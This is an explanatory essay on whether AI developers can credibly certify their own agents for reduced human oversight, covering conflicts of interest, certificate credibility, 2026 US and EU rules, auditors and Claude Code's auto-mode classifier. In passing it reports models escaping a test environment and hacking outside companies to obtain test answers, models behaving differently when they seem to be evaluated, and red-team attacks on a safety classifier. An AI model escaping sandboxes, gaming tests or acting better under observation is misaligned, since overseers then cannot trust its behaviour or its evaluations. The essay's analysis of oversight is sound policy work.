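# Conflicts of interest when AI developers certify their own systems as trustworthy

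## What developers certify, and who decides today

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Increasingly, they sell AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with limited human direction. The developer mostly decides how limited that direction is. It also tends to earn more when it chooses less supervision, because a customer who must pay an employee to watch the agent saves less by buying it. Some critics conclude that developers are unfit to judge their own agents. Others reply that no outsider knows enough to do it better, and some would accept a developer's word if certain conditions hold.

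### Oversight and certificates

Human oversight means people approving, reviewing, monitoring or being able to stop what an agent does. Its strength varies. An engineer who reads every command before the agent runs it has far more control than one who skims a log the next morning. A loosening is any decision that lets an agent do more without human approval or review. Many loosenings don't look like safety decisions, such as raising the time an agent may run unattended from ten minutes to ten hours, or adding a "don't ask again" button.

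A certification is a statement, which others rely on, that a system meets a specified standard. AI developers more often make this statement in a system card than in a formal certificate. A system card is a report published with a new model, and it usually includes the results of safety tests. It can give little detail about how the developer reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Releasing a feature can also act as certification if customers assume that someone has checked it.

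In self-certification, the party that makes and sells a system also certifies it. A customer can certify the system instead, as a bank does when it tests a supplier's agent before letting its own staff use it. An independent party with no share in the sale can also do this, although in AI the developer often chooses that party and sometimes pays it. In delegated certification, which US aviation relies on heavily, the maker's own employees certify the system under powers that a regulator grants and supervises.

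A certificate is credible if the issuer would probably have withheld it had the system been unsafe. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write S for "the system is safe", U for "the system is unsafe" and C for "the developer certifies it". Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(U \mid C)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(C \mid U)}$$

If an outsider is 80% sure that a system is safe, and the developer certifies 95% of its safe systems and 90% of its unsafe ones (the numbers are invented), a certificate should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 81%. If the developer certifies only 10% of its unsafe systems, the certificate should raise that confidence to about 97%. The calculation does not depend on the developer's honesty, and a sincere developer with weak tests can certify as many unsafe systems as a cynical one with good tests.

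### An invented case: the coding agent

A hypothetical company sells a coding agent that writes a change to a customer's program, runs the tests and submits the result. An engineer at the customer then reads the change and merges it into the shared code that the customer's product runs on. The company is now deciding whether to let its agent merge changes without human review.

The company's records show how often reviewers reject the agent's work and what kinds of mistakes they catch, but the company has no set standard for deciding when the agent can work without review. It has to decide for itself whether unreviewed changes may cause a few more serious faults than reviewed ones, given how much time the customer saves; whether a fault that nobody exploits counts as serious; and over what period to measure. When it announces that the agent is "ready to merge on its own", it certifies the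 agent against a standard it chose itself.

If the developer is wrong, its customer may bear the damage, for example when a bad change takes the customer's service down for an afternoon. The harm may instead fall on third parties, such as patients whose records leak from a clinic that runs on the customer's software. These people never agreed to the setting and probably don't know it exists.

### Conflicts of interest

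In 1993, Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave what has become the standard account of conflicts of interest, writing for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On his account, a professional's judgement should serve a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the validity of a piece of research. A conflict of interest exists when conditions are such that a secondary interest, typically money, tends to influence that judgement unduly. Thompson did not regard the secondary interest as shameful, since doctors need incomes and researchers need grants. It becomes a problem when it gets more weight in the judgement than it should.

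On Thompson's account, a conflict of interest is a situation, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in the defendant has a conflict before she opens the file, and she still has it if she rules impeccably. Thompson aimed rules at situations because outsiders can seldom tell what motivated someone but can find out who owns shares.

He also offered a way to grade conflicts. Undue influence is more likely the larger the secondary interest, the longer and closer the relationship behind it, and the more discretion the person judging has. How serious the result is depends on how much the primary interest matters, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone reviews it.

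By these tests, the coding-agent company's conflict is fairly severe, even if everyone who works there is scrupulous. The revenue is large, and the relationship is permanent because selling the agent is the company's business. The company also has wide discretion, partly because the science is weak. Alex Mallen of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure test results reveal much about a model beyond the settings of the test. Nobody outside the company has the records needed to review its answer.

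### Where the developer decides

Merging code is only one setting in one product, and a developer makes decisions about its agents' freedom in at least four places, the earliest of which is training. Developers train a model to strike some balance between continuing a task and stopping to ask, and to accept correction when a person intervenes. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI does so in its Model Spec. Customers can adjust the model's behaviour with instructions, but they cannot retrain its underlying disposition and have little means of measuring it.

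Developers also influence oversight through product defaults. When Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in 2025, the agent asked the user before it edited a file or ran a command, and the user could turn these requests off. A user who does so is formally the one loosening oversight, but many people keep the default settings, so a developer that changes a default changes the oversight of many agents at once.

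For release decisions, the large developers have safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These are published policies stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Staff test a new model against the framework's thresholds, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards suffice. The frameworks deal mainly with extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a question like the merge setting may never come up under one.

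The last place is the developer's own offices, where developers use their agents to write software and do AI research, often before release and sometimes with access to the systems that train the next model. No customer is involved who could object, and developers usually don't announce this use. The coding-agent company has very likely let its agent merge the company's own code for months, and it will cite those months as evidence when it offers the setting to customers.

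### Who can overrule the developer

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model or loosening oversight of an agent. President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare.

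Events in June cast some doubt on whether "voluntary" is the right word. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both; the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. By then, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on future releases, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

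The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, titled its analysis of the outcome *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. Both seem partly right. The government can evidently stop a release, and no published rule specifies when it will. But its stated ground in June was national security, and its main concern has been what people could do with a model that is good at hacking. The June order does not make any agency responsible for the separate question of whether an AI agent can safely work unsupervised.

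On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* pointed out that companies face no penalty for breaking the accord and don't have to publish their audit results. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, noted that the accord closely resembles the pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023.

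Two bills in Congress would go further. One is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Few other proposals cover how developers use agents internally.

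The bill as introduced would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan is rewriting it, and the outline she released on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but she has not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, which would include audits where AI systems help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

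The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require NSA review before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reported that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Both bills were in committee at last report and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump will still be able to veto legislation.

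Some states already have laws on frontier AI. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they identify in their internal use of models. The state can fine a developer that departs from its own framework, which gives a self-issued certificate some legal weight, although the developer still writes the standard. New York's comparable law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

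The European Commission has the broadest standing powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, fine providers, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It uses these powers after the fact, and providers do not need its approval to release a general-purpose model. NPR noted that the Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

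In most circumstances, the coding-agent company could switch off human review without asking any of these authorities. The laws and bills target disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A faulty merge that exposes one clinic's patients falls far below that threshold, so the company decides whether to take that risk, along with any customer who thinks to change the setting.

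## The case that developers should not be the judges

Several critics think no company should decide alone, as the coding-agent company did, how much risk to take with other people's records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a "structural conflict of interest" when a developer competes on capability, speed and market share while also deciding which of its systems are too risky to release. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing. In Congress, Representative Gottheimer argued in November that voluntary testing can't replace a mandatory government review before deployment, MeriTalk reported.

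Others distrust developers even when developers ask for regulation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan to slow AI development. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that neither Amodei nor the rest of the industry should set the pace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, raised the suspicion that the plan would mostly benefit large companies like his.

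Put together, the critics' complaints make one argument:

1. The developer gains when it loosens oversight of its agents.
2. A stake like this tends to bend judgement, even honest judgement.
3. Outsiders cannot check the judgement, because the evidence is private and the tests are immature.
4. Much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people.
5. So the developer's certificate should carry little weight.

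### What developers say about their own incentives

Developers admit to commercial pressure. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make AI's risks more acute. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called that race "very real", though he thinks competition can also pull companies towards safer practices. In an essay from January, he had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz.

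In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude is central to its commercial success, which is central to its mission, and that a wiser civilization would develop AI with "less commercial pressure". It also acknowledges "a commercial incentive that might affect what dispositions and traits we elicit in Claude". That remark is about Claude's personality and self-image, but the same training determines how readily Claude stops to ask a person before it acts. A model that asks less often is more convenient to use, and outsiders have little means of telling whether a developer chose that disposition for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic also aims to give Claude more autonomy "as trust increases", and for now Anthropic makes most of the judgments about whether trust has increased.

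When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it similarly told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core of the business plan as getting AI to build better AI, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic gains from loosening oversight of the AI it uses internally as well as the AI it sells.

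The admissions in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The constitution seems better evidence, although a reputation for frankness also helps to sell Claude. Admitting to pressure is also different from admitting that the pressure changed a decision.

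Developers also have something to lose. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives a developer a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it would have if only its own mistakes could bring on the backlash. A company that loosens human supervision of its agents gets the resulting revenue itself, and tends to get it sooner than any backlash. The amount depends on how much supervision reduces an agent's value, so this premise can be checked against what developers charge for and what customers pay.

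### Why sincerity does not settle the matter

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that his concern gives way to the company's plans, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". This is too strong, because the two coincide whenever customers prefer the safer product. But the case against developers as judges needs only the milder claim that a stake in the outcome makes a favourable judgement more likely than the evidence warrants.

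Brundage and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone lying. Managers with a launch date might press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early, and people in a close-knit team might keep their doubts to themselves. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that a habit of "strategic overlooking" let safety problems persist despite formally correct procedures.

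At the coding-agent company, one engineer might decide that a fault nobody exploited isn't serious, another might measure faults over a single quiet month, and a third might drop a slow test that would have delayed the launch. Each of them could defend the choice. But if the launch date made all three choices slightly more likely, the final report will be much more favorable than one from a team that didn't care when the product shipped.

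Evidence on whether people behave like this comes from psychology and other industries. It includes experiments on people with a financial stake in their own judgement, comparisons of drug trials with different funders, and the case of Boeing, whose own employees certified much of the 737 MAX.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct so far. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions that served the company commercially, including a revised safety policy that dropped its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company something, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepted that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced some of the choices. Calvin and Amodei each chose their own examples, so a fair test would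 cover all of the company's close decisions, including those unknown to outsiders.

### What outsiders cannot check

Freedman and Hadfield base their argument on two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield write that the public knows about these failures only because the developers chose to disclose them. That is an overstatement for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had independently noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic much better because, by Freedman and Hadfield's account, nobody detected those break-ins at the time.

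Published test results still leave outsiders knowing less than the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. When developers let outsiders see more, it is usually under private contracts, and the developers can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

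In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Even an outsider with full access would have to rely on immature tests. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic told investors its models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which the company called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that the company also warned it may discover some of a model's abilities only after deployment.

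A developer that cannot trust its own tests has little basis for certifying its system, but an outside examiner using the same tests would have little more. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, but they concede that the top two are not yet feasible. Immature tests therefore give little reason to prefer an outsider's certificate, even though they justify doubting a developer's. The developers' record of incidents is relevant to whether outsiders would do better, especially the cases where outsiders found something the company had missed.

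### Who pays for a mistake

Customers can decline to buy the agent or keep human review switched on, but the clinic's patients can do neither. The companies that the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test. Kierans and colleagues compare the worst possible outcomes to a nuclear accident, in which the damage could be more than any industry could compensate.

The prospect of paying for harm is one of the few things that could outweigh the revenue from a loosening. If the coding-agent company had to pay for every leaked record, it would have a strong reason to withhold a doubtful certificate. That reason weakens to the extent that patients bear the loss. Either liability law or insurance could in principle shift the cost back to the developer.

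### How far a certificate should move an outsider

Suppose, for example, that 80% of coding agents are safe enough to merge code without review, and that a certifier passes 98% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 agents, 800 are safe, and 784 of those get a certificate.

A strict certifier passes 40 of the 200 unsafe agents (20%), and about 95% of the 824 agents it certifies are safe. A lax certifier passes 140 of the unsafe agents (70%), and about 85% of the 924 it certifies are safe. An outsider who initially put the chance that an agent was safe at 80% learns a lot from the strict certifier's pass but rather little from the lax one's.

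An outsider usually doesn't know whether a strict or a lax developer issued the certificate. If both seem equally likely, a pass should raise the outsider's confidence to about 90%, which gives the strict developer less credit than it deserves and the lax one more. Brundage and colleagues worry about this effect because careful developers bear higher costs, while careless ones can make similar claims for less.

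A refusal is far more informative. If even the lax certifier withholds its certificate, the outsider's confidence should drop from 80% to about 21%. Someone who distrusts developers can therefore believe them without contradiction when they report bad news about their own products.

The first four premises are all reasons to expect a real developer to be closer to the lax certifier than its tests alone would make it, but they don't show how much closer. To estimate that, someone would have to find out which of the developer's approved systems were unsafe, including those that caused no visible harm.

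### Discounting the developer's word, or taking away the decision

The argument above is only that outsiders should give less weight to what a developer says about its own system. Many critics go further and argue that developers should not be allowed to decide whether their own systems are trustworthy.

The premises directly support the discount, which requires only good reason to think that the developer would pass many unsafe systems. The discount also leaves the developer free to decide, while others adjust to how reliable its word is. For instance, a customer that handles medical records might keep human review in place until it had run its own trial. Amodei accepts much of this. He wants outside evaluators to have employee-like access to developers so they can verify the companies' claims, and he wants a law that requires testing and auditing.

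Taking the decision away from developers is justified only if somebody else would decide better. An outside examiner with no stake in the result but a poor understanding of the agents might also pass 70% of the unsafe ones, and its certificate would then be no better evidence of safety than the lax developer's.

The critics disagree about who should judge instead. Gottheimer thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. Brundage and colleagues, who see audits as a complement to a company's own safety work, don't want to rely entirely on governments for the expertise. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the people around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. In his view, supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government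 requires them and can impose heavy fines. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the conflict of interest returns whenever developers choose and pay their auditors.

Some of the critics have stakes of their own. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for licensed private verifiers, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems. By Thompson's standard, these are also conflicts of interest, though probably smaller than a developer's.

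The best argument that developers should not be the judges is that other people bear the harm, which would matter even if the developer judged the odds perfectly. Suppose that loosening an agent's restrictions brings a benefit B if the agent is safe and a harm H if it is not. If the developer is 85% confident that the agent is safe, loosening is worthwhile overall only if H is less than about 5.7 times B. But a developer that gets the whole benefit and bears a quarter of the harm will go ahead until H reaches about 23 times B. Better tests would not fix this, because the developer's confidence is already accurate in this example. Taking the decision away from the developer would fix it, but so would making the developer pay for the whole harm, if it could afford to.

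Courts don't let a judge with a conflict of interest hear the case at all, so a judge who owns shares in the defendant must step aside. This rule is workable because another judge can read the same file and understand it just as well. With an AI agent, the developer holds most of the evidence, and it isn't clear that anyone else could yet make sense of it.

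## The case that developers are the best judges available

Few people say outright that an AI developer is the best judge of its own agents, but President Trump comes closest. When AI companies signed the White House Accord in September, he praised their "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also said that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A generous reading is that developers decide beforehand and law enforcement deals with those that decide badly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have likewise stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

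Other allies of the developers make narrower claims. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in March against "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk", Broadband Breakfast reported. One can object to restrictive rules without thinking that developers judge safety well. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous writer behind amuse on X worries that a handful of licensed assessors would become gatekeepers, a concern more about how few there would be than about their competence. Some of the support for self-policing is commercial. At an October event in San Francisco, founders and investors said the hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI defence systems, according to AP's *AI founders cheer as Trump calls for industry to self-police* (2026).

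The argument worth testing is that developers are better judges than the alternatives. Its proponents can accept everything critics say about the developer's conflict of interest and still hold that any other judge would know less, get involved too late or have interests of its own.

### What the developer knows

A developer knows what it trained a model on, which unwanted behaviours appeared and what it did about them. It can also observe how its agents are used. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, and concluded that effective oversight will need new ways of monitoring agents after release. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users, who let it run more freely, did so in about 9%. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice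 as often as a person interrupted it. No outsider could have produced these figures without Anthropic's records.

Giving outside auditors a developer's records would close only part of the gap between what they know and what the developer knows. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which for a large developer would mean something close to a second company.

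But developers have much of this advantage because they keep their records private and decide whom their staff may talk to. They could share more, so they can't fairly cite their own secrecy as a reason to leave the decision with them. The argument is stronger for the practical knowledge of the people who built the system, which is hard to pass on to outsiders even when the developer cooperates.

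Developers lack some evidence too. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning tended to be longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a developer's staff may be testing a slightly better-behaved agent than the one customers get.

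Usage records avoid that problem but have a different gap. The coding-agent company learns about many faults when reviewers reject the agent's changes. Once the company certifies the agent to merge changes without review and lets it do so, those rejections stop, and the company loses much of its evidence about how the agent performs in the setting it certified.

### Customers and employees who can leave

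Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned." Developers sell to the same customers repeatedly, so a certificate that proves wrong can lose them sales for years.

Suppose the coding-agent company would earn G by dropping human review, and would lose L in future business if customers learned that it had certified an unsafe agent. Let q be the chance that the agent is unsafe, and d the chance that customers find out if it is. A company that cares only about money will keep the review when

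$$q \times d \times L > G$$

As an invented example, suppose G is $10 million, L is $200 million and q is 15%. If customers always find out, the expected loss is $30 million, which is more than G, so the company keeps the review. If they find out one time in five, the expected loss falls to $6 million, which is less than G, so the company drops it.

Reputation works well against frequent, obvious failures, because customers will abandon an agent that breaks their software every week faster than any inspector could act. It is much less effective when failures are rare or silent, like the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records months later. The benefits of loosening supervision, however, appear immediately. Business customers who use a less supervised mode of Claude Code submit around 25% more proposed code changes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic is making Claude Code more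 autonomous*.

The loss L also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, such as the clinic's patients. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made the same complaint about the whole industry when he told AP that the American people suffer the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

Employees may be a better check than customers, since they see problems that customers can't, and a developer that drives away its best researchers will struggle to replace them. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned this autumn, was well placed to judge whether the threat of losing such people is enough to keep a developer careful. He told AP that he was worried about letting the companies police themselves, and that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

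### Reviews slower than releases

Robinson also said that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". A full outside review can take about as long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, NPR reported. Under the voluntary standard it follows, at least 20 are often necessary. If a developer released a model every six weeks, a review of 20 business days would take up two-thirds of the interval.

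Agents also change between releases, whenever a developer alters their tools, instructions or default settings. A developer can rerun its own tests overnight, while an outside body may have a queue. amuse on X describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the effect of a ban. Requiring outside approval for every change would also delay safety fixes.

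Developers choose the pace of testing, which weakens this argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio four days. A tight launch date also shortens the developer's own testing, although its staff can start on unfinished versions of the model.

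Outside review needn't cover every model, either. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to retain licensed organisations to assess, on a continuing basis, whether their safety frameworks are adequate, including for models they use internally. That could work even if a developer produced a new model every month, though a safety framework may not cover details like the merge setting. Outside approval of every change to an agent may be too slow, but that is a poor reason to reject outside checks on how the developer makes those changes.

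### Everyone else's interests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Accenture, the consulting firm that supplies Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

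Governments are hardly neutral. Trump has staked political capital on the AI industry's success, and in September he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. By then, Anthropic had faced both the June export controls and an attempt by the Pentagon to label its models a security risk, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). An agency under such an administration could be too lenient with the industry and too harsh with one company. A rival developer would understand the technology better than an agency, but it would benefit whenever a competitor was denied certification.

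All this is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because conflicts differ in size and direction. By Thompson's standard, the free computing METR gets from AI companies is a small interest compared with a developer's revenue from the product under review. METR says it takes no other payment from those companies. A rival has a strong reason to find fault, so if it examined an agent and found none, outsiders should give that result considerable weight.

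A system can also have more than one judge. In the earlier example of 1,000 coding agents, about 85% of those the lax developer certified were safe. An auditor might pass as many of the safe agents as the developer does, but only 50% of the unsafe ones instead of 70%. If the two make their mistakes independently, about 92% of the agents that pass both are safe. The improvement shrinks if they rely on the same flawed tests, and disappears if the auditor copies the developer's verdict.

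### Oversight that catches little

The developers' most persuasive argument is that some human oversight isn't worth keeping. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve command after command stop paying close attention. Claude Code's users approve more than nine requests in ten. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, has seen the same thing. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

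In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. According to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the mode lets the agent work longer unattended and catches more dangerous commands. A classifier, here an AI system that judges whether an action is safe, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval if it can't make progress.

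Anthropic compared auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions, with human approval by 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking less often. Turan assumed the fatigue, so the simulation can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

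An agency that mainly feared blame would probably keep requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes. If the agent deletes a customer's database in auto mode, which doesn't require those approvals, everyone can see who allowed auto mode, but if a tired engineer clicks "approve" on the same command, the engineer takes the blame and nobody asks who required the approval. The agency could therefore refuse to relax a rule even when doing so would reduce harm, whereas a developer has a commercial reason to look for such changes. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Resilient Cyber, argue that making people approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

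However, a high approval rate doesn't show that the agent is safe. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust. A careful reviewer will also approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless, so a high rate doesn't show that the reviewer is useless. The reviewer's usefulness depends on the share of dangerous requests they stop.

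Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence because it measured that share, but Anthropic benefits from the result. An Anthropic engineer described the standard as whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a low bar. The comparison would have been fairer to people if it had included rarer prompts that showed whether the user could undo the action. Outsiders did some of the other testing. Apollo Research attacked auto mode in simulations, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in the material the agent read, and none succeeded.

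Even if auto mode is as good as Anthropic thinks, the coding-agent company can't rely on that result, because its engineers review finished code rather than approve commands, and people seem to treat the two tasks differently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk actions, such as changes to production systems. The coding-agent company could test whether its reviewers are worth keeping by planting known faults among the agent's changes and counting how many they catch.

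### When knowledge outweighs bias

Suppose a developer's tests reveal a share k of the unsafe agents, and the developer approves a share b of those anyway. An outsider with no stake would detect a share e. If both pass every safe agent, the developer is the better judge when

$$k(1-b) > e$$

If the developer can detect 80% of unsafe agents and the outsider 40%, the developer stays ahead until it approves half of the agents its own tests flagged. A big enough lead in knowledge can therefore make up for a lot of bias. But the formula can overstate the developer's advantage, because bias can also lower k. The engineers who measured faults over one quiet month and dropped a slow test never had to ignore a warning, because those choices had already reduced the number of warnings their tests would produce.

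The share b also covers warnings that never influence the decision. A developer's knowledge of its system is usually the knowledge of some of its employees. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's superior knowledge did little good, because the people who had it weren't making the decision. US aviation has long relied on manufacturers' knowledge through delegated certification, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that what engineers know can fail to influence what managers decide.

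A developer could be the better judge by this comparison and still have trouble convincing anyone, because outsiders can't observe k or b. The owner of a used car knows its faults better than a mechanic who looks at it for an hour, but sensible buyers still pay the mechanic. Similarly, the coding-agent company may be best placed to decide whether its agent can merge code unreviewed, and may even decide correctly. But the clinic would have little reason to take the company's word unless the company could show it something that the maker of an unsafe agent could not.

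## The case for self-certification under conditions

Some people would let the developer assess its own system, which it knows best, but change the consequences of certifying an unsafe one. On this view, outsiders can believe a developer's certificate if they would probably discover that it was false, or if the developer would lose more than it gained by issuing a false one.

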